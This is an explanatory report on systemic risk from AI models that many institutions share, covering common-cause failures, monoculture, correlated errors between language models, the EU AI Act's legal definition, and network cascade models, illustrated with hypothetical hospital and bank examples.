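# Systemic risk from AI widely used in institutions: how failures spread and why their causes are hard to trace

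## Complex systems, systemic risk and the AI that institutions share

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that a fault in widely used AI disrupts a large part of a system, such as a country's hospitals or banks. Economists developed the idea of systemic risk to explain banking crises. Researchers now apply it to AI because many institutions depend on the same AI models and suppliers. They also borrow from complexity science, which studies how a system's behaviour arises from the interactions of its parts.

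In a hypothetical case, forty hospitals use the same software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software company rents access to a general-purpose AI model from a developer, which runs the model in another company's data centres. One Tuesday, the developer replaces the model with a newer version, while the hospitals change nothing. The new version gives slightly lower scores to patients who describe chest pain in vague terms. By evening, all forty hospitals have left people waiting whom they would have treated at once on Monday.

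The update is a common cause, meaning a shared component or event that makes several systems fail at once without one causing another to fail. On Wednesday, some of the hospitals notice the problem, switch the software off and go back to sorting patients by hand, which takes longer. Ambulance crews start driving to a forty-first hospital that never bought the software, and it fills up and turns ambulances away too. This is a cascade, in which one failure causes others, which cause more. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Using several models, or delaying the update at half the sites, would have limited Tuesday's failure, but once ambulances are taking patients elsewhere, spare beds matter more than the choice of software.

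### What makes a system complex

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) takes its definition of a complex system from a 1962 essay by Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research. Such a system has "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way". Simon wrote that even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, "it is not a trivial matter to ...", though he did not say it was impossible. A developer that tests an AI model before release is examining one part of such a system, so the results may not show how the whole will behave.

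Emergence means that a system shows a pattern that none of its parts has alone and that nobody designed. The regional shortage of emergency care on Wednesday emerges from many local decisions, each of them sensible.

Nonlinearity means that effects are not proportional to their causes. Suppose the forty-first hospital can treat 100 emergency patients a day and normally receives 90. It can treat ten extra patients a day without a backlog, but with twenty extra, the backlog grows by ten patients every day.

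Tail risk is the risk of rare but very large losses. Suppose each of the forty hospitals has its own software, which fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. On average, 0.4 hospitals have a failure on any given day, and five or more fail on the same day about once in 55 years. Now suppose all forty use the same software, which has the same failure rate but fails either everywhere or nowhere. A regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference, because it is still 0.4 a day, but the software now fails at all forty hospitals at once three or four times a year. Researchers call this shared dependence a monoculture.

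### Systemic risk in finance and beyond

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares definitions of systemic risk from several fields. It traces the concept's prominence to the aftermath of the Great Depression and its formal development to the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s. One of the most cited definitions comes from George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who in 2003 wrote of "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as distinct from breakdowns of single components. Steven Schwarcz, a legal scholar, centred his 2008 definition on a chain of losses that an event sets off along a line of institutions or markets. Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems with methods from physics, gave a similar definition for networks in general, contrasting independent failures with interdependent, cascading ones.

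These definitions cover different events. Tuesday's events at the hospitals meet Kaufman and Scott's definition if emergency care breaks down across the region, but they don't meet Schwarcz's, because no hospital's failure caused another's. Wednesday's events meet both. Kaufman and Scott's wider definition seems better for AI, because forty institutions that fail together through one supplier can harm the public as badly as forty that fail in sequence, and an analyst who looks only for chains will miss the first kind of failure. The EU's 2010 regulation on systemic risk in finance also uses a wider definition, which covers a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy, and does not require a chain.

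Hacker and colleagues identify four features of systemic risk in the definitions they collected. The harm reaches a large part of the system. It can include collective harm beyond the sum of individual injuries, such as the collapse of an institution's function. It may be irreversible, and its course is hard to predict because the parts of the system are connected. For example, ChatGPT wrongly connected a Norwegian man with child murder. This seriously harmed him, but Hacker and colleagues would not necessarily call it systemic if such cases remain exceptional. They would if false output became so common that people lost trust in their sources of information, including evidence in court. The four features help sort clear cases, but they set no threshold for how many people or institutions a failure must reach, so borderline cases remain a matter of judgement.

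### The layers between an institution and its AI

The forty hospitals have a contract with one software company, yet their decisions depend on at least five groups of people:

- The cloud company owns the data centres and rents out computing power. If its service stops, every model that runs only there stops too.
- The model provider trains the general-purpose model and decides when to change it.
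- The integrator builds the model into a product for a particular use, in this case the ranking of patients.
- The deployer is the institution that uses the product. It sets the procedures around it, including when staff may overrule a score.
- The staff read the output and act on it, ignore it or work around it.

The EU's AI Act has legal names for the middle three layers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A downstream provider integrates a model into a system, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act's list of "operators" includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not companies that only rent out computing power. One company can occupy several layers, because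 the definition of a downstream provider includes a firm that integrates its own model.

Two quantities describe how far institutions depend on shared AI. Adoption is the share of institutions that use AI. Concentration is the degree to which those users rely on the same few suppliers, and it can differ between layers. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, which runs from near 0 for many small suppliers to 1 for a monopoly.

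Suppose each of eight software companies had supplied five of the forty hospitals. The index for software would be 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125. If four of the companies build on one model and four on another, the index for models is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. If both model providers rent from the same cloud company, the index at that layer is 1. A hospital manager comparing the eight rival products would see a varied market. A survey of only whether the hospitals use AI would show 100 per cent adoption but would not reveal the shared supplier.

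### Four levels at which the risk can arise

Hacker and colleagues sort AI systemic risks into four levels, according to what the model is connected to.

| Level | How the failure becomes systemic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services depend on one model or platform, so they share its faults | A leading language model's bias reaches hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Different models fail together because they resemble or affect one another | Models with similar training data make traders react alike and worsen market swings |
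| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or reinforces what a model produces | Grok, a chatbot, produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into decisions with high stakes | Predictive policing carries past bias into decisions about where to send police |

The first level does not depend on how advanced a model is. A small model built into hundreds of services can cause more disruption than a large one that few people use. The dispute over EU law, discussed below, also involves this point.

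The scheme sorts risks by location, so a single level can contain more than one mechanism. The second level includes models that fail alike because they were trained on similar data, which is a common cause, and software agents whose actions affect one another, which can produce a cascade. The levels also overlap. The hospital case belongs to the first level because forty hospitals share a model, and to the fourth because the model ranks patients inside a public service. The scheme is therefore more useful as a list of places to look than as a way to count separate risks. A risk at the fourth level can also arise within a single institution. One police force can entrench its own past pattern of enforcement, and the damage is systemic because the rest of society relies on the police.

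### How complexity science came to AI risk

Early writing on AI risk mostly divided the risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that some dangers fit neither category, such as AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence. They proposed a "structural perspective", which looks at how AI and its surroundings shape each other.

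*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024; last revised May 2025) combines this perspective with complexity science and divides structural risks into three groups. In the first, a social condition comes before the hazard, as when commercial rivalry leads a firm to release a model before it has finished testing. In the second, the technology comes first, as when the algorithms that select content on social media change what people believe. The third consists of harmful feedback loops, in which social conditions and technology keep making each other worse.

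Kilian concedes that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, since every interaction sets off more. And if most AI risks have structural causes, as Kilian argues, calling a risk structural is little help to an investigator deciding where to intervene. The historical parallels are also loose. One runs from the first coal-fired power plants and railways to the equipment of the Second World War, and nobody could test a chain that long the way an engineer tests a fault. The paper does give investigators a reason to look beyond the last event before a failure, to the incentives that led a developer or a hospital to act as it did.

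Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, emphasized inequality and politics. They argued that nobody can assess a technology apart from the society that uses it, because outcomes emerge from long-term feedback between technology, inequality and collective decision-making. They proposed using models that can represent both short-term and long-term effects, and involving the public more in the assessment.

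Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, make the most direct case that AI systems are themselves complex systems. They point to rapid nonlinear growth in the inputs to AI, abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, feedback loops, cascades and tail risks. They use this to derive rules for governments, chiefly that regulators should act early, even with incomplete information.

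Their evidence is stronger for some of these properties than for others. The growth in computing power has been measured directly, but for cascades they rely largely on evidence from other networks, such as power cuts that take down internet connections and so cause further power cuts. They write that similar dynamics in AI "could—and perhaps already do—arise". They present this fairly, as a hypothesis, and do not establish how often real AI failures spread in this way.

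### The definition in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gave systemic risk from AI a legal definition with three conditions, set out in Article 3(65) of the European Commission's online text. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", through either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The amendments of July 2026, available in full on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition.

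Kolt and colleagues argue that the definition largely ignores the unpredictable and cascading nature of risks in connected systems. Their criticism is too strong, because they quote only the definition's list of harms and leave out its closing words about the value chain. The Act's explanatory text also weakens their criticism. The list of systemic risks on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page ends with the danger that one event sets off a "chain reaction" affecting an entire city, community or field of activity. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but create no duties, so this counts for less than a mention in Article 3 would.

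Part of the criticism still holds. The value chain runs from the model to the products built on it and then to the institutions that use them. Hacker and colleagues call spread along this chain vertical, and contrast it with the horizontal spread among users that concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the hospital case, Tuesday's failure travels down the value chain, but Wednesday's reaches a forty-first hospital that buys from no one in that chain. If the model's fault qualified as a systemic risk, the crowding at that hospital could still count as part of the harm to public health. It would be much harder to argue that the definition covers a cascade that moved only sideways, between institutions with unrelated suppliers.

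The condition about high-impact capabilities excludes more. Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read the word "specific". On the first, the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models, which would exclude almost everything, since older models can also discriminate or assist a cyberattack. On the second, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. On the third, the risk need only come from an ability those models have, such as writing text, even if simpler models share it. They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading fits the rest of the law best. The reasoning on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page also suggests this reading, because it starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

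On that reading, the hospital failure probably falls outside the legal term, because an older or smaller model could misjudge vague descriptions of chest pain just as easily, and forty hospitals could depend on it just as heavily. The classification also has what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target problem. When developers release better models, an existing one may no longer be among the most advanced and may lose its classification, even though the same institutions still use it for the same decisions.

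The law also lets the European Commission classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk when its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This makes wide use relevant to the classification, but the condition in Article 3(65) still applies.

Limiting the heaviest duties to developers above a threshold gives firms a clear rule, spares small companies and lets officials concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Hacker and colleagues accept such limits as policy, but they object that the Act writes the limit into the meaning of systemic risk, as if other models could not cause it. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which developers must address it. This criticism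 is more persuasive than the other because it still applies when the law is read in full.

A hospital's ranking software may still come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The amendments on EUR-Lex postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for one class of these systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. They describe the requirements as a response to risks inherent in AI systems, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. A product could therefore meet all these requirements even if forty hospitals relied on the same supplier.

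## Why institutions that use similar AI fail together

The forty hospitals all failed on the same Tuesday because they shared a model. Such joint failures are more likely when more of each institution's risk comes from what it shares with the others.

### How a shared model changes the odds

Suppose ten banks use AI to approve payments, and each bank has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a month would be about 600 million times the age of the universe.

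Now suppose that a tenth of each bank's risk comes from a model that all ten use. Reliability engineers have a standard calculation for this, the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of each unit's risk that comes from a common cause. Here β is 0.1 and each bank's total risk p is 0.01. The shared model fails with probability βp, or 0.1 per cent a month, and takes all ten banks down with it. Each bank also has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance that all ten fail together is therefore

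βp + ((1 − β)p)¹⁰ = 0.001 + 0.009¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

This is 0.1 per cent a month, or about once in 83 years.

Each bank still has a 1 per cent risk of failing each month, so a supervisor who examined the banks one by one would see no change. Counting the months in which two or more banks failed would hardly help, because such months make up 0.43 per cent of all months without the shared model and 0.45 per cent with it. The shared model changes how many banks fail in the worst months, but a supervisor could wait decades to see one of those months.

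Under this formula, reducing the shared part of the risk makes a joint failure less likely. With β at 0.01, all ten banks would fail together about once in 830 years. If every bank instead halved the risk from its own causes, the chance of a joint failure would still be 0.1 per cent. Adding an eleventh bank as a backup would not lower that chance either if it used the same model.

The calculation assumes that a shared fault disables either all the banks or none, but real faults often disable only some. Banks configure a model and check its output differently, so a fault might disable six of the ten. Joint failures are also rare, which makes β hard to estimate. But multiplying the separate risks can greatly underestimate the risk of joint failure, even for two systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents, programs that use a model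 to take actions with little human input, when they share a model. It reports a correlation of 0.92 between two agents' failures. At that correlation, two agents that each fail 1 per cent of the time would fail together about 0.92 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent if their failures were independent.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Sharing an algorithm can also lower welfare when nothing breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates, with welfare defined as the total value of the people hired. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available.

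Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. If errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings become less likely as they put more pairs in the wrong order, each firm can expect to hire someone of the following value:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
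|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if neither did.

The proof of the general result starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a firm's own ranking. The firm that hires first does equally well with either. If it uses the algorithm, the firm that hires second does better with its own ranking, because its top choice is often still available. Using the algorithm too would force it to hire the second candidate on the shared list, and a second choice is on average worse than a first.

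Next, suppose the algorithm improves until a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own ranking. The firm would do better still if both firms used their own rankings, because a rival with a less accurate ranking more often leaves the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

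The argument depends on two conditions: the first choice from a new ranking must be better than the second choice from a ranking already used, and a less accurate rival must leave better candidates to choose from. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and for three candidates when the errors follow a normal distribution. In Plackett–Luce, another common ranking model, sharing a ranking has no effect.

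The losses are also small in most of their examples. In one, welfare is about 4 per cent lower when both firms use the algorithm, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

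*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can match or beat a variety of algorithms if it combines several independent estimates of each candidate. In its simulations, such a combined algorithm performed best, closely followed by a variety of algorithms, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. This is a good answer to the worry about average accuracy, but it does not help with breakdowns, because every firm would still depend on one system.

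### People whom every system fails

An average can hide who bears the errors. A person whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, unless every bank makes the same mistake. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it as a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, the expected share of applicants wrongly refused by all three is 0.1 per cent. H is the actual share divided by this expected share. If the actual share is 2 per cent, H is 20. If the banks make identical mistakes, the actual share is 10 per cent and H is 100. Dividing by the expected share keeps H from rising merely because the systems are inaccurate. A regulator would also need to know the actual share,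 since H can be high when very few people are affected.

To test whether shared training data raises H, Bommasani and colleagues used datasets that included 1,000 German credit contracts and a US Census survey of 3.6 million people. They trained a separate model for each of several predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models were trained either on records of the same people or on records of different people from the same dataset. Sharing records generally led to more people whom every model got wrong, although some comparisons showed no difference or the reverse. The models' error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

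In the Census data, H stayed near 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss individuals whom every system fails.

Sharing a general-purpose model had less consistent effects. In one experiment, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of the same photograph collection, while CLIP had learned from much broader data.

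Models built on the same base had more similar failures when only a final layer was trained on top of the unchanged base than when the whole model was retrained. So how an institution adapts a shared model may affect how closely its errors match those of other users. The models were small by current standards, and the experiments tested predictions on research datasets, not the decisions of real employers or banks.

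### How often different models make the same mistake

Institutions that buy AI from different developers may still get similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models on multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

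| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was about 5 points higher. This suggests that errors may become more alike as models improve. Errors would also become fewer, so the total number of shared errors could still fall.

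Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated, and 75 per cent if every firm had used the same model. But every firm had the same job description, so perfectly accurate rankings would also have agreed. The 20 per cent therefore includes people the firms had good reason to reject, and is better evidence of how much the models agree than of how often they err.

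If the developer's name is a poor guide, an institution needs another way to find models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested two possible methods on 38 models. They collected about 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them in meaning and in form.

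The researchers compared form using a file-compression program, which can store two texts together in less space if they share patterns. They repeated the process after scrambling each text so they could remove the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared. The remaining result measured differences in how the models put text together.

The researchers then gave the models ten other sets of questions and scored how often each pair of models made the same error, with 0 meaning no more than chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs most alike in form to 0.086 for the least alike. Differences in meaning barely changed the score, which was 0.141 at one extreme and 0.139 at the other. After allowing for the models' ability and differences in meaning, the correlation between difference in form and shared failure was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122).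 It was negative on all ten sets of questions.

The effect is modest, and even the pairs least alike in form shared more errors than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a combined system more reliable. Their method is still promising for buyers because it needs only a model's responses.

### What counts as too much agreement

All these scores compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models, so researchers have to decide what counts as independence. Suppose two models each answer 75 per cent of questions correctly. Both always get the easy half right, and on the hard half each is right half the time, independently of the other. Both are wrong on 12.5 per cent of all questions, twice the 6.25 per cent expected from their accuracy alone. Researchers who allow only for accuracy will therefore find excess correlation,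 which disappears if they also allow for difficulty.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that this choice matters a great deal in practice. Two of them had worked on the earlier studies of hiring and of language models' errors. They reanalyzed the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. After they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

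But the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the result won't show the shared weakness. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

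Jo and colleagues concluded that the Helm data cannot show whether its models form a monoculture. The Hugging Face data was clearer, because the models fell into clusters that matched their origins better than their skills in particular subjects. They recommend that researchers justify their baseline and sample in advance, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines and explain any differences.

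This criticism applies only partly to the study by Tieman and Markou, because its baseline accounts for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. The baseline does not fully account for questions that most models get wrong. That matters less for the study's main finding, which is about which pairs of models fail more alike than others, because difficult questions affect every pair.

An institution faces the same number of joint failures whichever baseline a researcher uses. In the example, both models are wrong on 12.5 per cent of questions. But the reason they fail together affects which remedy will work. If some cases are hard for any system, adding a second model will help little, and the institution needs better information or expert staff for those cases. If the models share a blind spot, adding a model with a different origin may help.

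### Whether people adopt the models' errors

Shared errors do more damage if the people who consult the models repeat them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for such repetition among users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The study first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

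That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 40 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about a particular event.

To see whether people had picked up the errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The users' forecasts moved towards the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But both were moving towards the truth, and once he allowed for this, the remaining influence was not statistically significant.

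This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. A busy loan officer may have less reason to doubt a model's output.

### What several suppliers achieve

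One remedy is for institutions to use different models. Suppose five of the ten banks switch to a second model that is just as reliable as the first, and the two models fail independently. All ten banks would then fail together about once in 83,000 years instead of once in 83. At least five would fail together about once in 42 years, twice as often as before, because a failure of either model would be enough. Using different models makes the largest failures much rarer but smaller ones more common, which is worthwhile if customers of five failed banks can turn to the other five.

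Most of the gain from a second supplier disappears if the two models tend to fail at the same time. If the second model fails in half the months when the first one does, all ten banks fail together about once in 167 years. That is twice the average wait with one supplier, whereas independent failures would make it a thousand times as long.

Measurements within single systems also suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of company. In all six comparisons in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, giving one agent a different model made failures significantly less correlated. Choosing that model from another company didn't consistently reduce the correlation further, but the study tried only one model from the same company and one from another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews AI that writes and tests software, also calls company names weak evidence of independence,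 because developers train on overlapping public data. It recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again whenever a model changes. To do this, an institution would first have to find out which models its suppliers use.

A single institution can also run several models and compare their answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a score measuring the benefit of extra versions was 0.27 for three versions by one model and 0.44 for versions by different models. Changing the programming language or the instructions helped much less. But even the best mixture was less reliable than the strongest single model, so adding weaker models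 for variety can reduce reliability.

Shared training data also limits how well developers can prevent models from failing together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) proved in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that producing several accurate models from one dataset that rarely all fail on the same person requires more data in the worst case, however the developer trains them.

Models trained on the same data can all fail on people who are missing from it. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such patient. If it contains none, every model trained on it may miss this form of the disease, because nothing in the data distinguishes these patients from healthy ones. A sample of 5,000 cuts the chance to 0.7 per cent, and a sample of about 7,000 brings it below 0.1 per cent. In general, the amount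 of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the highest acceptable chance that all the models fail on such a person.

The outlook is better when errors come from chance events in training, such as the random numbers with which a model starts. Cohen and colleagues proved that repeated training on the same data can then help, if the training method is replicable. This means that, with the same random numbers, it would usually give a person the same result even if it had learned from a different sample. If one model has a chance q of being wrong about someone, and the method gives inconsistent results with probability at most ρ, then for most samples the chance that k models are all wrong is at most

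(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5 per cent and ρ at 1 per cent, the limit for five models is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples. But replicable methods need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is usually more efficient to divide the data and train each model on a separate part. They prove their results for yes-or-no decisions and leave open what happens when the models share a general-purpose base.

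### What diversity costs

Dividing the training data among several models gives each less to learn from, so each may be less accurate. Buying from several suppliers can also reduce accuracy, because some institutions must then use a worse model than the best available. Each additional model also needs its own testing and monitoring.

Variety among models also makes decisions more arbitrary. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, which researchers call multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes some controlled multiplicity as desirable where uniform decisions are a greater concern than arbitrary individual ones, but notes that the public remains sceptical of deliberate randomness. Lending may be such a case, since an applicant refused by one bank can try another. Multiplicity is harder to defend in emergency care. If two hospitals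 use different models, patients with the same symptoms may wait for different lengths of time, and few can go to another hospital to be ranked again.

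## How one failure spreads to other systems

Using different models makes institutions less likely to fail together, but a failure can still spread from one institution to another, as it did when ambulances spread Wednesday's problems to the forty-first hospital. Whether such a cascade soon stops or keeps growing depends on how many more failures each failure causes.

### The reproduction number

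Suppose a bank's AI agent wrongly records that a company is insolvent and sends the record to ten other institutions. Each has a 9 per cent chance of accepting it and sending it to ten more. On average, one failure directly causes 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 further failures. This average is the reproduction number, R, a term from the study of epidemics.

Each of those failures causes another 0.9 on average, so the next round adds 0.81 and the one after it 0.729. When R is below 1, the rounds add up to a finite total:

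1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

In the example, the expected total is 10 institutions, including the first. It would be 2 if R were 0.5 and 100 if R were 0.99.

When R is close to 1, a small change in R therefore has a large effect on the expected size of a cascade. If every institution sent its records to 11 others instead of 10, R would rise to 0.99 and the expected cascade would grow from 10 institutions to 100. Each institution would have added only one partner, so none would see much reason for concern. With 12 recipients, R would be 1.08 and the sum would have no limit, although a real cascade would end when it ran out of institutions to reach.

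A single cascade can be much smaller or larger than the expected size. With ten recipients and R at 0.9, 39 per cent of cascades end with the first failure, while about one in 60 reaches more than 100 institutions. Cascades can also die out by chance when R is above 1. If each of the ten recipients had an 11 per cent chance of accepting the record, R would be 1.1, but about 81 per cent of cascades would still die out. Five cascades in a row would die out about a third of the time, so a regulator who sees a few do so has only weak evidence that R is below 1.

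The calculation also treats all institutions as equally connected. Suppose instead that they exchange records in both directions, and that half have 2 partners and half have 18, so the average is still 10. A record is nine times as likely to reach an institution with 18 partners as one with 2, so the average recipient can pass it on to 15.4 others. With a 9 per cent chance at each, R is about 1.4, compared with about 0.8 if every institution had 10 partners.

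### Institutions that compare several sources

Many institutions compare several sources before they act, so their chance of accepting an error depends on how many of those sources contain it. The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). In his model, a member of a network fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold.

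Suppose banks exchange fraud warnings, and each bank's AI flags a customer once at least a fifth of its partner banks have flagged that customer. Each bank is a node in the network, each agreement to exchange warnings is a link, and a false flag is a failure. A bank with five or fewer partners will copy a single false flag, because one partner is at least a fifth of the total. Watts called such nodes vulnerable. A bank with six or more partners will not copy a single false flag.

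One false flag can spread through a large random network if

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ / z > 1

Here pₖ is the share of banks with k partners, ρₖ is the share of those banks that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of partners. The factor k appears because a flag is more likely to reach a bank with more partners. The factor k − 1 counts the partners to which that bank can pass it. The left-hand side is therefore a reproduction number that counts only vulnerable banks. If the links are random and the threshold is one fifth, it takes these values:

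| Average number of partners | Left-hand side | Can one false flag spread widely? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.34 | No |

When there are very few links between banks, the flag can't spread far. Adding links at first helps it spread by creating more routes through the network, but further links start to block it because each bank compares it with a larger number of correct records.

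This protection can fail when several banks share a model. A bank with eight partners ignores a false flag that one partner has but copies it when two have it. If the shared model produces the same false flag at all the banks that use it, many other banks can reach that threshold at once, and the dense links then help the flag spread. Watts also found that global cascades were very rare in networks only just sparse enough to allow them, but reached almost every member when they occurred. A long period without cascades is therefore weak evidence that a well-connected network is safe.

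In the model, a failed node never recovers, but a bank can withdraw a false flag. The model's thresholds would also be hard to measure. An AI system that weighs many pieces of evidence may have no fixed threshold, and an update from its developer may change how it weighs them.

### Work that moves to the next institution

The forty-first hospital received no false information. It received more patients than it could treat. The physicists Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai studied this kind of cascade in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). In their model, each node has a capacity

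C = (1 + a)L

where L is its normal load and a is its safety margin. When a node fails, its load moves to other nodes, and any node whose load then exceeds its capacity fails too.

In a network of institutions that use AI, the nodes could be hospitals and the links could be the routes by which patients move between them. A hospital fails when it has more patients than it can handle. Faulty software can start a cascade of failures by slowing the hospitals that switch it off, as on Wednesday.

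Suppose ten hospitals each receive 100 emergency patients a day and can treat 120, so a, their spare capacity as a share of normal load, is 0.2. For simplicity, assume a closed hospital's patients spread evenly over the others. If one hospital closes, the other nine receive about 111 patients each and cope. If two close, the other eight receive 125 each, which is more than they can treat, so they fail too.

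Now suppose the hospitals form two separate groups of five that never take each other's patients. If one hospital closes, the other four in its group have 125 patients each and also fail, but the other group is unaffected. If the two groups were linked, one closure would mean losing one hospital instead of five. But if two hospitals in the same group closed, all ten would fail instead of five. In general, N linked hospitals can survive m closures only if the safety margin a is at least m/(N − m).

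Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found a similar pattern in losses that pass between banks. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), they proved that dense links make a financial system more stable when shocks are small but spread the losses when shocks are large enough.

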